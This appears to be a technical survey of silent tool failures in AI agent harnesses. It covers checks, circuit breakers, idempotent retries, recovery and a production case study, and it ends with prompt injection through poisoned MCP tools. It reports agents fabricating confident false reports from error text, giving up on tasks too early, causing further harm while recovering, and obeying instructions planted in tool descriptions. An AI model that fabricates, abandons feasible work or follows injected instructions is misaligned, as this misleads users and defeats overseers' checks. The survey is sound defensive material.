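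Naming recovery tools in the warning changed the catalogue results too. Wrong answers fell from 70.1% to 37.2%, but correct answers also fell, from 14.1% to 9.8%. Naming the tools apparently made agents more willing to abandon a suspect count, but it seldom led them to a better one.

The studies also measured different things. SilentGuard would look harmful in the catalogue if it were judged only by completed tasks, because its main benefit is to replace wrong answers with admissions that the answer is unknown.

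When both systems ran on ToolMaze, SilentGuard completed 36.0% of tasks with silent faults and Outcome Monitors completed 30.5%. On tasks without faults, SilentGuard completed 52.5% and Outcome Monitors completed 57.1%. SilentGuard withheld nothing in these runs, so the figures don't show whether withholding helps when a substitute tool is available. The closest evidence comes from the live-service results, which suggest that agents do well when the harness both blocks a bad call and offers a way to correct it.

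### Other systems that enforce checks

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also discards results that fail a check. Each tool has a precondition that must hold before the call and a postcondition that the result must satisfy. Only results that pass enter the record of trusted facts that the agent uses in later steps.

On three groups of tasks with MCP tools, GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% success with the full ToolGate system, 52.5% without preconditions and 46.2% without postconditions. ToolGate rejected 29.4% of calls, 17.6% before they ran and 11.8% because of their results. More than half of the rejected results were empty, and an empty result can be correct. The experiment shows that postconditions helped agents finish tasks, but not how well they detect a broken tool, because it did not include deliberate tool faults or report how many good results ToolGate rejected.

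In *VReAct* (2026), a pilot study of a similar design, code-based checks caught malformed, empty and repeated output. Some well-formed answers without supporting evidence passed all of these checks, and only a judge model rejected them.

Checks can also block an agent's actions. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested four rules that block airline bookings or cancellations that break company policy. The rules raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new runs found almost the same gain. One rule accounted for nearly all of the improvement and was right all 161 times it blocked an action. Another was right only 5% of the time. A warning that was wrong that often would be a nuisance, but a rule that blocks actions can stop legitimate work, so developers need to measure each rule separately.

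A harness can also wait until the agent finishes before deciding whether to accept the outcome. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested this on simulated retail tasks. The agent's own model reviewed up to eight of the most recent messages, without access to the database. It rejected 83 of 137 failed runs (61%), but also 16 of 92 successful ones (17%). Failed runs that the system accepted fell from 57.2% to 21.0% of all runs. The review cost less than one cent per run, but it came too late to prevent any refunds or cancellations by the agent.

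## Keeping the pipeline running with a suspect tool

Withholding a suspect value protects one answer, but it leaves the agent's task unfinished, and other tasks may use the same tool. The harness has to keep as much work going as it safely can, and someone has to correct earlier work that relied on bad output.

### The order of responses

A cautious harness can work through six decisions:

1. **Contain the result.** Withhold the value and pause any action that could depend on it.
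2. **Decide whether a retry is safe.** Repeating a query is usually harmless, but repeating a payment may charge someone twice.
3. **Switch to another source,** if there is one that doesn't share the fault.
4. **Continue with the parts of the task that don't need the tool.**
5. **Answer with a stated gap** if the rest of the answer is still useful.
6. **Hand over to a person** if the missing value decides something important or irreversible.

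Zhou and colleagues found that existing agent systems offer little support for this kind of escalation when a first attempt at recovery fails. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) tested a harness that chooses its response by the type of fault, within limits on attempts, time and cost. With one recovery attempt allowed, it completed 94.0% of tasks, compared with 85.3% for a harness that only retried and 88.2% for one that replanned the whole task. Suresh Babu and Agrawal designed both the simulated faults and the recovery rules, so the advantage may be smaller with unfamiliar faults.

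Containment should stop the actions that do lasting damage and leave the others running.

| Action | While the tool is suspect |
|---|---|
| Reading other sources, drafting, unrelated calculations | Continue |
| Calling the suspect tool | Send test queries only, and keep the results from the agent |
| Payments, orders and bookings | Stop until a person approves them |
| Deletions and overwrites | Stop |
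| Emails and customer messages | Save as drafts |
| Notes in the agent's long-term memory | Stop, or label as unverified |

If the agent has already read the bad value, the harness can't easily determine which later steps relied on it, because the model processes its whole history at every step. The safest rule is to pause every irreversible action in that run, including those that seem unrelated.

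### Circuit breakers

Even after the harness withholds a bad result, the next call may return another. To prevent this, engineers use a circuit breaker, a switch in the harness that stops calls to a failing tool and later tests whether it has recovered. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* describes three states. The thresholds below are defaults from *CircuitBreaker*, part of the Java library Resilience4j.

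| State | What the harness does with calls | When the state changes |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Sends them to the tool and counts failures | Opens if at least 50% of the last 100 calls failed |
| Open | Rejects them immediately | Becomes half-open after 60 seconds |
| Half-open | Lets 10 trial calls through | Closes if fewer than 50% fail, and otherwise opens again |

These settings suit a busy web service. A tool that an agent calls 20 times a day would take five days to reach 100 calls, so its breaker needs a smaller window. Reflectoring's *Implementing a Circuit Breaker with Resilience4j* gives an example of a breaker that opens when 70% of the last 10 calls fail.

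If the breaker counts only errors, no threshold will catch silent failures. By default, Resilience4j counts exceptions as failures, which are errors that the calling code raises. The broken stock-lookup tool returns 120 with a success code every time, so its recorded failure rate is 0% and the breaker stays closed. Silent failures can also close an open breaker. If the tool goes down briefly and comes back with the faulty update, the breaker counts ten wrong answers as successful trials.

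The harness should report failed checks to the circuit breaker as failures. Resilience4j's *Class CircuitBreakerConfig* has a setting that changes the breaker's state based on a call's result. One failed exact check is enough to open the breaker if a repeat confirms it. Flags from learned checks should open it only after they add up to an alarm, for example with the CUSUM test.

A breaker can also miss a failure if it covers too many kinds of calls. If one stock query in ten uses the warehouse filter and all of those fail, the tool's overall failure rate is 10%, far below a 50% threshold. A separate breaker for queries with that filter would record a 100% failure rate and block only those queries.

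A 60-second timer gives an overloaded server time to recover, but it won't fix a tool that a vendor's update has broken. AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* recommends that administrators be able to open or close a breaker by hand, and Resilience4j has a "forced open" state. After a silent failure, the breaker should stay open until the tool passes tests with known answers. Users' requests are poor tests because nobody knows the right answers in advance.

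### How many times to retry

Retrying is most useful for brief faults, and Dip and colleagues found that even blind retry works well on faults that clear within a call or two. But agents sometimes keep retrying for longer. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) reports a run in which the agent called the same failing tool 12 times in a row.

A retry limit has to cover the whole system. If the agent retries a call three times and the underlying software also retries each attempt three times, the tool can receive 16 calls. Increasing the wait between attempts gives an overloaded tool a better chance to recover.

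A tight limit on tool calls may barely reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In *ToolMisuseBench*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) ran three simple rule-based agents on 1,000 simulated tasks. The agents completed 25% of the tasks whether the limit was 4 tool calls or 32. Two of the agents could repair their requests, and they recovered from about half of the timeouts and renamed fields. None of the three agents completed a task with a permission or rate-limit fault, however many calls it had left.

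### Retrying without repeating an action

An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a price to £10 is idempotent, but adding £10 to a bill is not. After a timeout, the action may never have happened, may have happened before the response was lost, or may still be in progress.

An idempotency key is a label that identifies one intended action. The service stores the key with the outcome, and if it receives the same key again, it returns the first outcome without repeating the action. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues combine keys with a check:

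1. Send the action with a key.
2. If the service reports a clear success or failure, stop.
3. If the outcome is unclear, wait and then read the records to see whether the action happened.
4. If it happened, stop. If it did not, send it once more with the same key.
5. If the records don't settle the question, report a failure.

The check must cover the whole intended result, because the service may complete only part of an action. For example, it may create an invoice row without an amount.

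This procedure sharply reduced duplicates in their simulation and raised success on the customer task from 64% to 100% at the highest fault level. Checking seems to matter more than retrying. In a separate test, agents that retried without checking succeeded about 58% of the time and duplicated actions in 42% of runs. Agents that checked but never retried succeeded 80% of the time and duplicated actions in 20% of runs. Agents using the full procedure succeeded 72% of the time and duplicated actions in 28% of runs, which Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues regard as comparable to checking alone.

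Checking cannot always reveal whether a timed-out request was lost, whatever model the agent uses. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) considers a request that times out but is still in progress. Suppose an agent always finishes the task within time $T$ if its first request was lost. It must then send a second request within $T$. Let $\lambda$ be the delay before new records become visible. If the first request takes effect more than $T + \lambda$ after the timeout, every check the agent makes before resending gives the same result as if the request had been lost, so the agent resends it and the action happens twice.

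Li tested this with six simulated services, including billing and email. The table shows how often four models duplicated an action, first with the services' normal interfaces and then with interfaces that accepted a key for every non-idempotent write.

| What happened to the first request | Normal interfaces | Keys available |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the response was lost | 9% | 4% |
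| It took effect, but the service reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| Half of a batch took effect | 25% | 0% |
| It took effect after a delay | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% |

A strong model can handle a lost response without keys. In a larger comparison, the six strongest models duplicated an action in only 0.5% of runs where a response was lost. Waiting can solve the delayed case if the delay is short and known. When requests took effect after 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking avoided almost all duplicates. But when the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, 16% of runs still had a duplicate after an hour's wait. Automatic retries by client software reduced the share of tasks completed without duplicates from 72% to 50%, so developers should turn them off for actions that don't accept keys.

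The harness should assign a key to each planned action and store it before the first attempt, because a model may not reuse the same key when it repeats an action. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes a small trial in which a model labeled its own actions and gave new labels to actions it was repeating. Deriving the key from the content of the call is also less safe, because two identical calls can both be legitimate. On recorded runs, content-based keys would have blocked every harmful action in 14 to 18 of 30 bad recoveries, but they would also have matched necessary actions in 30 runs.

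### Switching to another source

A fallback that shares a database with the original tool may return the same bad data, although a broken filter in one won't necessarily affect the other. The harness should run the same checks on the fallback and confirm that it supplies all the necessary fields, since a daily total, for example, can't replace a live count for a single warehouse.

A fallback can also fail if all the agents switch to it at once. Suppose agents send the stock-lookup tool 300 calls an hour and the warehouse reporting system can answer only 100. If the harness redirects every call, the reporting system may slow down or stop, and retries will add to the load. The harness can reserve the fallback for urgent requests, reuse recent answers that passed their checks, and queue the remaining requests. The fallback needs its own circuit breaker.

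### Answering with a gap or handing over

If there is no good substitute, the agent can often finish the rest of the task. The harness should pass on the missing value as "unknown", with the reason and the time, and never as zero or a blank that another program might read as zero. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* argues that later steps can recover from a report that data is unavailable, but not from an invented value that nobody recognises as false.

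An agent that is allowed to report a gap may give up too soon. Gupta (2026), in *AgentFaultBench*, compared recovery advice with a neutral reminder to take one more turn. The advice listed the unfinished steps and told the agent to report the task as incomplete if any step remained blocked. The advice lowered GPT-4o mini's success from 65.7% to 57.4%. In all 20 cases where the neutral reminder led to success and the advice did not, the service had imposed a limit of one or five seconds. The agent could have waited, but it made no more tool calls and reported the task as incomplete.

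The advice had no clear effect on two other models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. But GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer model, succeeded with the neutral reminder in 17 cases where it failed with the advice, and there were no cases where only the advice succeeded. On a set of related tasks, revised advice with more information about what had happened produced the correct final state in 161 of 192 planned runs, compared with 142 for neutral feedback. The harness should tell the agent which faults are temporary and how long to wait, and allow a gap only after that.

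When the harness hands over to a person, it should include the original request, the withheld value, the failed check and a list of paused actions. Handing over can be safer than a weak check. In Li's tests, the strongest models duplicated 13% of actions they could not look up, but about 30% of non-idempotent actions they could look up. They usually asked a simulated operator, who knew the truth, when they had no records to read, but when records were available they relied on searches that did not yet show the action.

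### How well agents recover

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, test whether agents choose the right response by controlling what is still possible. There are three scenarios:

- **The original path is still usable.** The tool may fail several times, but retrying can work.
- **An alternative is available.** One tool stays blocked for the whole task, so the agent has to use another.
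- **The task is impossible.** Every route is blocked, so the agent should stop and ask for help.

The first two scenarios separate good judgement from luck, because an agent that always retries will look capable if the faults happen to clear. Faults lowered the success rate in 69 of the 70 combinations of seven models and ten task groups, by up to 46.7 percentage points. The test was severe, with faults in up to 40% of calls. Chen and colleagues could not score the third scenario because the underlying benchmarks give no credit for stopping, so the results don't show whether agents recognise an impossible task.

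They also gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, notes on recovery. The notes listed substitute tools, how often tasks had recovered from each kind of fault, and rules such as retrying at least once, checking a substitute's data for missing fields, and confirming every detail before an irreversible action. On 402 retail tasks not used in training, the notes raised success under faults from 20.1% to 36.9%. Adding training on simulated faults raised it to 40.8%. Without faults, the untrained model completed 64.3% of tasks.

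The notes helped much less with silent faults.

| Fault | No notes | Notes | Notes and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 12.4% | 32.5% | 38.1% |
| Malformed response | 11.5% | 36.8% | 37.8% |
| Missing data | 20.6% | 29.1% | 33.6% |
| Stale data | 28.9% | 31.6% | 37.0% |
| Wrong values | 33.8% | 29.2% | 39.8% |

The substitute list and the rules accounted for most of the benefit, and a developer can write both in advance. The recovery rates are harder to maintain in normal use. The researchers updated them after each task using the benchmark's score for whether the agent had succeeded, which a live system seldom has. They also assumed that a call with a visible error had done nothing, so the test does not cover half-completed actions. The extra retail tools they added read the same data as the originals, so switching to them would not help if that data were wrong.

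Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) relied more on training in *PALADIN*. They inserted faults into recorded tool calls, had GPT-5 write recovery steps, and trained four models on more than 50,000 of the resulting examples. When a tool fails, PALADIN also finds the most similar of about 55 stored failures and follows its recovery plan. Gemma 3 12B's recovery rate rose from 23.8% to 89.7%, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 21.8% to 79.8%. Without the stored plans, the trained models reached 61.4% and 48.6%, so training alone accounted for only part of the gain.

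The extra care lengthened Gemma's average run from about 2.1 steps to 3.2. GPT-5 simulated the tools, graded the results, and supplied the recovery steps PALADIN learned from, so the figures may overstate PALADIN's performance. PALADIN starts its recovery when it detects an error during a call, so a count of 120 returned with a success code would not trigger it.

### Cleaning up

By the time a check fails, the tool may have been wrong for hours. The first task is to find the last known good response, which is the last one that passed a test capable of exposing this fault, not just the last one that looked normal. If a daily test query passed on Monday morning and failed on Tuesday, every response in between is suspect. Running the test more often leaves fewer responses to investigate.

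Next, an engineer traces what used the suspect responses. They list every answer, stored memory and write that used one, then add whatever used those, and continue until nothing new appears. This is possible only if the harness logged each response and the runs that read it. The log can't show which parts of the history a model relied on, so the list should include everything an agent produced after reading a suspect response.

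Each item then needs a suitable correction:

- Recalculate answers and reports from good data, starting with those that others depend on.
- Delete stored memories, or replace them with corrected ones.
- Reverse writes where possible, such as by restoring an old price.
- Where reversal is impossible, limit the damage. A refund returns the money from a mistaken charge, and a second email can correct the first.

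Agents shouldn't improvise recovery. Trofimov and Novikov examined recorded runs in which an agent's code failed after some of its actions had taken effect. They estimate that 24.6% of the agents' attempts to recover did further harm (95% confidence interval 15.6% to 34.4%). In the 30 harmful cases they confirmed, the damage was still there at the end of the run. Two thirds of these cases were duplicates. In others, the agent ordered the wrong product or emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled.

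The original failures were errors in the agents' code, mostly in one simulated shopping app, so the rate may not apply to bad tool output. The harm is still relevant because reversing an action also changes live records. Before reversing a write, the harness should confirm that the write took effect and that nobody has already corrected it. It should then let the agent reverse only the writes on the list. A search for repeated calls caught 75% of duplicates in the sample but only 41% of all harm, so it is not enough to find the damage.

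### Readmitting the tool

A tool should not return to service just because its errors have stopped. Reasonable conditions are that:

- the vendor or an engineer has identified the cause and fixed it;
- the request that exposed the fault now gives the right answer;
- a varied set of test queries passes, including enough random ones to expose a fault that affects few requests;
- the results agree with a source that doesn't share the fault;
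- the tool has run for a trial period in which the harness checked its results without using them.

The harness can then restore access in stages, starting with reading and ending with irreversible actions. It should reset the alarm score to zero and leave the suspect period out of the baseline. These conditions apply only to accidental faults. Revoking and restoring a hostile vendor's access is a security decision.

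### The stock-lookup tool from alarm to readmission

Suppose the retailer's harness tests the tool at 06:00 each day by querying the stock of a warehouse that doesn't exist. The correct answer is zero. The test passes on Monday, and the vendor releases the faulty update at 14:00 that day.

At 16:40 the agent asks about Leeds and the tool returns 120. A learned check flags the count because it is far outside the usual range for Leeds. The harness withholds it and tests the count identity, which also fails. Repeating the queries gives the same numbers, so changing stock doesn't explain the failure. The harness opens the breaker for warehouse queries and pauses orders and messages in every run that has used one. Queries about total stock continue, because 120 is close to the sum of that morning's warehouse reports.

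For Leeds, the harness switches to the warehouse's own report, which listed 31 products at 06:00. The agent drafts a delivery plan with that figure and notes its source and time, but does not place the order. A manager phones the warehouse, confirms that about 30 products are in stock, and approves the delivery.

The 06:00 test is the last known good response, so an engineer reviews every warehouse count since then. The log contains seven from before the alarm. Five are from before 14:00 and closely match the warehouse reports, so the engineer clears them. The other two, for Bristol at 15:10 and Hull at 15:30, are both 120. The harness didn't flag either one because it had no normal range for those warehouses.

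After reading the Bristol count, the agent cancelled a delivery and saved a note that Bristol was well stocked. The engineer deletes the note, and the manager checks that nobody has rebooked the delivery before reinstating it. The Hull count appeared only in a draft email, which the agent rewrites in a new run that doesn't contain the bad figure.

On Wednesday the vendor repairs the filter. A query for the made-up warehouse returns zero again. The tool counts 28 products in stock in Leeds, 88 elsewhere and 116 in total, so the identity holds, and the Leeds figure matches the warehouse's report. After a batch of random warehouse queries also passes, the harness spends two days comparing the tool's counts with the reports while hiding those counts from the agent. On Friday the agent can read warehouse counts again, but a manager still approves each order that depends on them. That requirement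 ends after a week with no failed checks.

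## A case study of silent failures in a production system

The stock-lookup example assumes that every check works and that every alarm reaches someone who can act on it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a live system where these assumptions often failed.

The system is a personal assistant that one person runs on a single Mac. It handles messages on WhatsApp and Discord and has about 40 scheduled jobs, such as monitoring new research papers and writing an evening digest. By June 2026 it had 4,286 automated tests and a daily audit with 827 checks on whether the system follows its own written rules. Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu completed post-mortems for 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated indicator looked normal.

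### Five classes of failure

Wu sorts the incidents by how the failure escaped notice.

| Class | Incidents | What happens | Role of tool output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment quirks | 1, plus 6 lesser events | Correct code behaves differently on the production machine | None directly |
| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | Code expects a file location or format that production doesn't use | Small: one parser misread a model's replies |
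| Swallowed errors | 5 | A layer of software hides an error or removes its cause | Large: some errors came from model providers |
| Fabrication | 4 | Bad input becomes a plausible false report | Large: the bad input reaches a model as data |
| Skipped steps and blind diagnostics | 8 | Someone forgets a deployment step, or a diagnostic tool can't see the fault | Some: blocked tools returned empty output |

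Several of the incidents that Wu describes in detail show what can happen once bad output from any source is inside a system, though none of the incidents began with an outside vendor's tool returning wrong answers.

### How an error message became a news report

In the central incident, an encoding fault led to a false story about Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models:

1. A nightly job used a language model to extract notable points from about 290 saved notes, so that a later model call could look for connections between them.
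2. Some text from the web contained a malformed character. The code that wrote the model request crashed partway through and left the request incomplete.
3. The system's adapter, which forwards requests to model providers, could not read the incomplete request and returned an HTTP 400 error, the web's code for a bad request.
4. The job's logging code wrote the error to standard output, the stream that the calling script saved as data. The cache filled with lines such as "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
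5. The later model call treated these lines as points from the notes and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
6. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

The model invented a story even though it could see the words "HTTP Error 400". In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, by contrast, an explicit server error produced no dishonest answers with the main prompt. The difference may be due to how the error reached the model. The benchmark returned the error in reply to a request for one value, whereas Wu's system gave the model the error lines as source material and asked it for themes.

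Wu added several defences, including stripping malformed characters and putting a warning in the prompt. The most important defence, a change of a few characters, sent log messages to the error stream so they could no longer enter the data. Rejecting any cached entry that began with "HTTP Error" would also have stopped this report, but not one based on an error worded differently.

Other systems also return error text in apparently good data. When Panthi and Abdelfattah ran their learned checks on recorded traffic from public APIs, 69 of the alarms (11.7%) were for error messages inside responses marked as successful.

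### Other false reports

Wu calls a system "fail-plausible" when it turns an internal error into coherent but false output, and counts three more incidents of this kind.

In one incident, the system stored an automatic alert in the chat log as if the assistant had written it. Just over half an hour later, the user asked a question about software architecture that had nothing to do with the alert. The model replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert, and told the user to give a scheduling program full access to the disk. Following that advice would have needlessly weakened the computer's security.

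In another case, an evening digest falsely announced that the user's software had been publicly released. The model had received a list of papers closely related to the project and inferred that the project must have been released. The papers were real, so checking the input for errors would not have helped. Wu's remedy is to label each item with its source and reliability.

In the last case, the model call for a weekly review failed. A backup script then sent leftover headings as if they were the review and recorded that a model had written it. An ordinary script produced this false report, although Wu describes all four incidents as cases of a model turning bad context into false content.

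Wu also gave the models increasingly strict instructions not to invent things, including a list of forbidden phrases from past incidents. In one job, the targeted patterns, such as long chains of supposed causes, became 53% to 92% less common. This drop shows that the model followed the instructions about wording, but not how many false claims remained, because a model can make the same false claim in other words.

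### Empty output and lost causes

The longest failure lasted 60 days. Backups to an external drive kept failing with a permission error, and Wu tested and rejected six explanations over several weeks. The cause was a macOS security feature that denied scheduled programs access to the drive. The same feature had blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty output that the system recorded as normal. The tools now save their error messages separately, so a check that finds nothing and a check that is denied access give different results.

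In another fault, an error message lost its explanation as it passed through three layers of software. An evening digest failed two days running with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The circuit breaker for the main model provider had opened, and the daytime jobs had already used up the backup provider's free quota. The backup's response contained this explanation, but each layer passed on less of it, until only the general error code was left. The failure triggered an alert, but the person who received it could not tell what to fix.

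An agent caused a third failure by writing "task complete" in HEARTBEAT.md, which it was using for notes. The system reserved that filename for a control file. If the file contained any text, the model was instructed to answer with a code word when nothing needed attention, and another component removed the code word before sending the message. The user received no replies for 13 hours. The system now prevents models from writing to files with special functions.

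### How long failures lasted and who noticed

Wu reports that failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days, although the paper also describes a nine-hour outage in which all three alarms failed. Failures lasted longest where no test ran, such as in operating-system permissions or in the monitoring itself. Wu estimates that detection took 10 to 100 times as long as repair.

People reading the system's output caught about 70% of the failures, by noticing that a digest seemed shallow or that a daily report had not arrived. Wu's *Why Your Control Plane Is a Convergence Engine, Not a Policy Engine* (2026) describes one case in which nobody had added a new job to the schedule. The user noticed 48 hours later, after the job had missed two nightly runs.

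The 70% is an estimate. Wu labels the shares "qualitative" and gives no numbers for most other ways of finding a failure. The operator was also unusually attentive, setting aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as a user would. Reading works well for catching a missing or strange report, but a reader would question a stock count of 120 for Leeds only if they knew roughly how much stock Leeds has.

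Wu tried to automate some of this reading by having a language model review the previous day's output. The model found real faults, including a fabrication, but it also reported a complete message as truncated because it had seen only a sample of the text.

### What the audit caught

Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the audit could have caught them. The rules in force before each incident would not have fully caught any of the 15, but would have given a partial warning of two. In 12 cases, no rule covered that type of failure. Wu judged that the rules added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat in 13 of the 15 cases (87%).

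The audit's detection rate of zero is partly a result of how Wu chose the incidents. Wu included a failure only if every indicator looked normal, so the 15 could not include one that the audit caught in time. Wu makes this point about the automated tests, which also have a detection rate near zero, but it applies to the audit too. The 87% is a judgement about future failures, not a count of repeats that the rules stopped.

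Rules written after a failure may mainly catch the same failure again. Two days after Wu corrected a missing line in one script, an automated tool introduced the same mistake into eight others. Wu also uses scanners that search all the code for a known type of mistake. No mistake covered by a scanner had recurred by the end of the study, but the oldest scanners, from early April, were only about two months old.

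### Testing a detector by breaking the system

Sixty-seven of the audit's checks had never worked. The audit program read each check's code from one field, but these checks stored theirs in a field with a different name, so the program ran empty code and recorded a pass. Wu reports that this continued for months, but according to Wu's posts, the first version of the audit dates from April, so it probably lasted about two months at most.

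Wu discovered the empty checks by breaking a rule on purpose and seeing no alarm. Every new check must now raise an alarm when the fault it should catch is introduced, and the change is then undone. The method also exposed checks that searched the code for a phrase and found it only in their own text.

A planted fault reveals far more than a long quiet period, because a dead check is quiet too. Let $\alpha$ be a working check's false-alarm rate and $d$ the share of faults it catches. The probabilities of no alarm are:

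| Test | Working check | Dead check |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ good responses | $(1-\alpha)^n$ | 1 |
| One planted fault | $1-d$ | 1 |

If a working check flags 0.1% of good responses ($\alpha$) and 95% of planted faults ($d$), it has about a 90% chance of flagging none of 100 good responses. A broken check would also flag none, so this result is little evidence of whether the check works. A working check misses a planted fault only 5% of the time, so a broken check is 20 times as likely to miss one. Good responses alone can never show that an exact check is working, because it should pass them all.

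The retailer could test its check that the counts for Leeds and elsewhere add up to the total by giving the harness a recorded count of 120 for all three. The test should use a copy of the harness, so that no agent reads the false counts, and should continue until the alarm reaches a person.

A programmer describes a similar problem in *When a Commit Guard Cannot Run, It Must Block* (2026). A scanner that checked code changes for forbidden content had lost some of its protection, but its output looked the same as when it found nothing wrong. The programmer added a health check that confirms the rules are present, the scanner is installed and other software runs it. A change can't go through unless the scanner can run.

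The test must cover the deployed detector. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested agents that extract values from technical datasheets. In 50 runs, the researchers removed tools the agent needed to verify a value and set the value to one that would pass an accuracy check. Scoring the output alone flagged none of the runs, while a detector that looked for skipped verification flagged all 50. But the live service doesn't include the rule for skipped verification. Another rule, which it does include, raises a flag if the search for a quoted value crashes, but not if the search runs and fails to find the value.

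Deliberately breaking a system also tests only the faults that somebody thought to plant. Wu's system caught all 16 faults in one planted set, but only after Wu added checks for some that it missed at first. When Panthi and Abdelfattah tested their own monitor on faults modelled on these incidents, it caught about 46%.

### Safeguards that caused failures

Several safeguards caused incidents. A function for retrying failed operations stopped 20 scripts partway through. An audit compared the list of planned jobs with the computer's schedule and added any missing jobs, but a naming mismatch made it add a duplicate entry three times. Wu now lets audits report differences but not change anything.

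During the nine-hour outage, a night-time filter silenced two alert channels, including the one for emergencies. A monitoring program recorded a warning but didn't send it, and a restart script reported success without checking. The outage led to another rule, and alerts about the message gateway now travel by a route that doesn't depend on the gateway.

Wu also tries to retire an old mechanism before adding a new one. Incidents became less frequent in the five weeks after this change, but Wu cautions that other changes may explain the decline.

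### How far the results apply

Wu's figures come from one system on one operating system, so they are not estimates for agents in general. The operator classified the incidents with help from Claude, which also co-wrote the post-mortems and drafted the paper. Nobody independent has repeated the classification, but Wu has published the post-mortems, so others could do so. According to an April post, the system had been in production use for 12 months, but according to the paper, that use began in March 2026.

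The study also leaves out every failure that nobody had found by June. These may include the longest-lasting failures, and they probably include the ones whose output looked most normal.

A broader study, *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), found 170 silent failures in 1,030 recorded runs from seven agent frameworks. This supports the view that silent failure is common, but the runs were security-related coding tasks, so they don't show how long a failure lasts in a live system or who notices it.

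### Other production incidents

The best-documented comparable case involved an automated pipeline without a language model. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for many websites, had a major outage on 18 November 2025. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), the chief executive's post-mortem, traces the outage to a change in database permissions. According to InfoQ (2025), a query that had always returned a clean list of columns began to return duplicate rows as well.

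The query succeeded, so this was a silent failure at first. Another program used the result to build a file for detecting bots. The file doubled in size and went out to machines across the network, where the software that read it crashed because the file exceeded a size limit. Prince writes that the team first suspected an attack, then stopped the spread of the file and restored an earlier version.

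A check for duplicate rows could have stopped the file before it left the database team's systems. The size limit detected the problem, but the software had no safe response. Keeping the last good file would probably have prevented most of the damage.

Amazon says that an outage on its shopping site involved an engineer following inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The wiki presumably returned its page without an error. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon disputes the wider account, saying that only one incident involved AI tools and that the underlying problem was a system that let one team's mistake spread too far. Without a technical post-mortem, outsiders can't tell how much the outdated page contributed.

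Strict checking by the receiving service can make this kind of fault obvious. In *A year of AI-agent incidents. The model is rarely the bug*, Arthur describes a February 2026 upgrade to the automation platform n8n that made a working tool generate invalid schemas. OpenAI's and Anthropic's services rejected the schemas with specific error messages. Workflows that had run for months failed on every call, so users knew immediately that the tool was broken.

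## Tools that return harmful content or hidden instructions

Most of the faults described so far lead to wrong answers. Tool output can also do harm directly if it contains abusive or dangerous text, another customer's data, or instructions that someone wrote for the agent to obey. An attacker may have caused any of these, and attackers can adapt to the checks.

### Abusive text and other people's data

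A harness can screen text with a classifier, a small model that scores each text and flags any that score above a threshold. On harmless chat data, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) measured false-alarm rates of 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.1% for Meta's Llama Guard 4. The rates may be higher for tool results, since a medical database or a court record can legitimately contain disturbing text. These classifiers flag offensive or dangerous subjects, so they would probably miss a politely worded page that gives the wrong dose of a medicine.

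Another customer's record is harder to recognise from its content, because it has the right fields and plausible values. A classifier that looks for personal details would flag the right customer's record too. The harness has the account number of the customer the agent is serving, so it can compare that number with the one in each record. If the records don't show who owns them, an engineer can set up two dummy accounts, store a unique phrase in one, and query the tool from the other. If the phrase appears in the results, the tool is leaking data between accounts.

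When this check fails, the harness should withhold the result and keep it out of the ordinary logs, where more people could read it.

### Instructions hidden in tool output

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in data that a model will read. The model reads the user's request and the tool's result as one run of text and can't reliably tell which parts have authority. This can happen even when the tool works correctly. On a marketplace, for example, sellers write the product names, so a seller could add a sentence addressed to shopping agents, and the catalogue tool would return it. A hostile vendor can also put instructions in the tool's description, which the model reads before it calls any tool.

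Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, measured how often such attacks succeed. They gave agents ordinary tasks and connected them to two servers, one with working tools and one malicious. They tried 45 attacks on 18 models, using 11 agent frameworks and one set-up that called a model directly. An attack counted as successful if the agent read a planted file, made a call containing the attacker's address or a planted secret, or contacted the attacker's test server.

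Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 valid runs (22.9%). The test server received the secret in 255 of them, or 2.8% of all valid runs. That figure is a minimum, because in about half of the successful runs the agent called a dummy tool that recorded the call but forwarded nothing.

The choice of model mattered far more than the framework. Attack success rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, while nine of the 12 framework set-ups fell between 23% and 26%. No framework deliberately inspected tool descriptions. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, because it rejects tools with duplicate names, and some attacks reused the name of a trusted tool.

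Attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in only 10 runs, but in four of those the model's output identified the injection before the model made the harmful call. Harness designers therefore can't assume that a model won't carry out an attack it has identified.

Twenty-six of the 45 attacks used the tool's description, so the 22.9% is not an estimate for instructions in tool results. Shaikh and Montaruli based the attacks on published techniques, which may have been in some models' training data.

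### Trusted tools that changed

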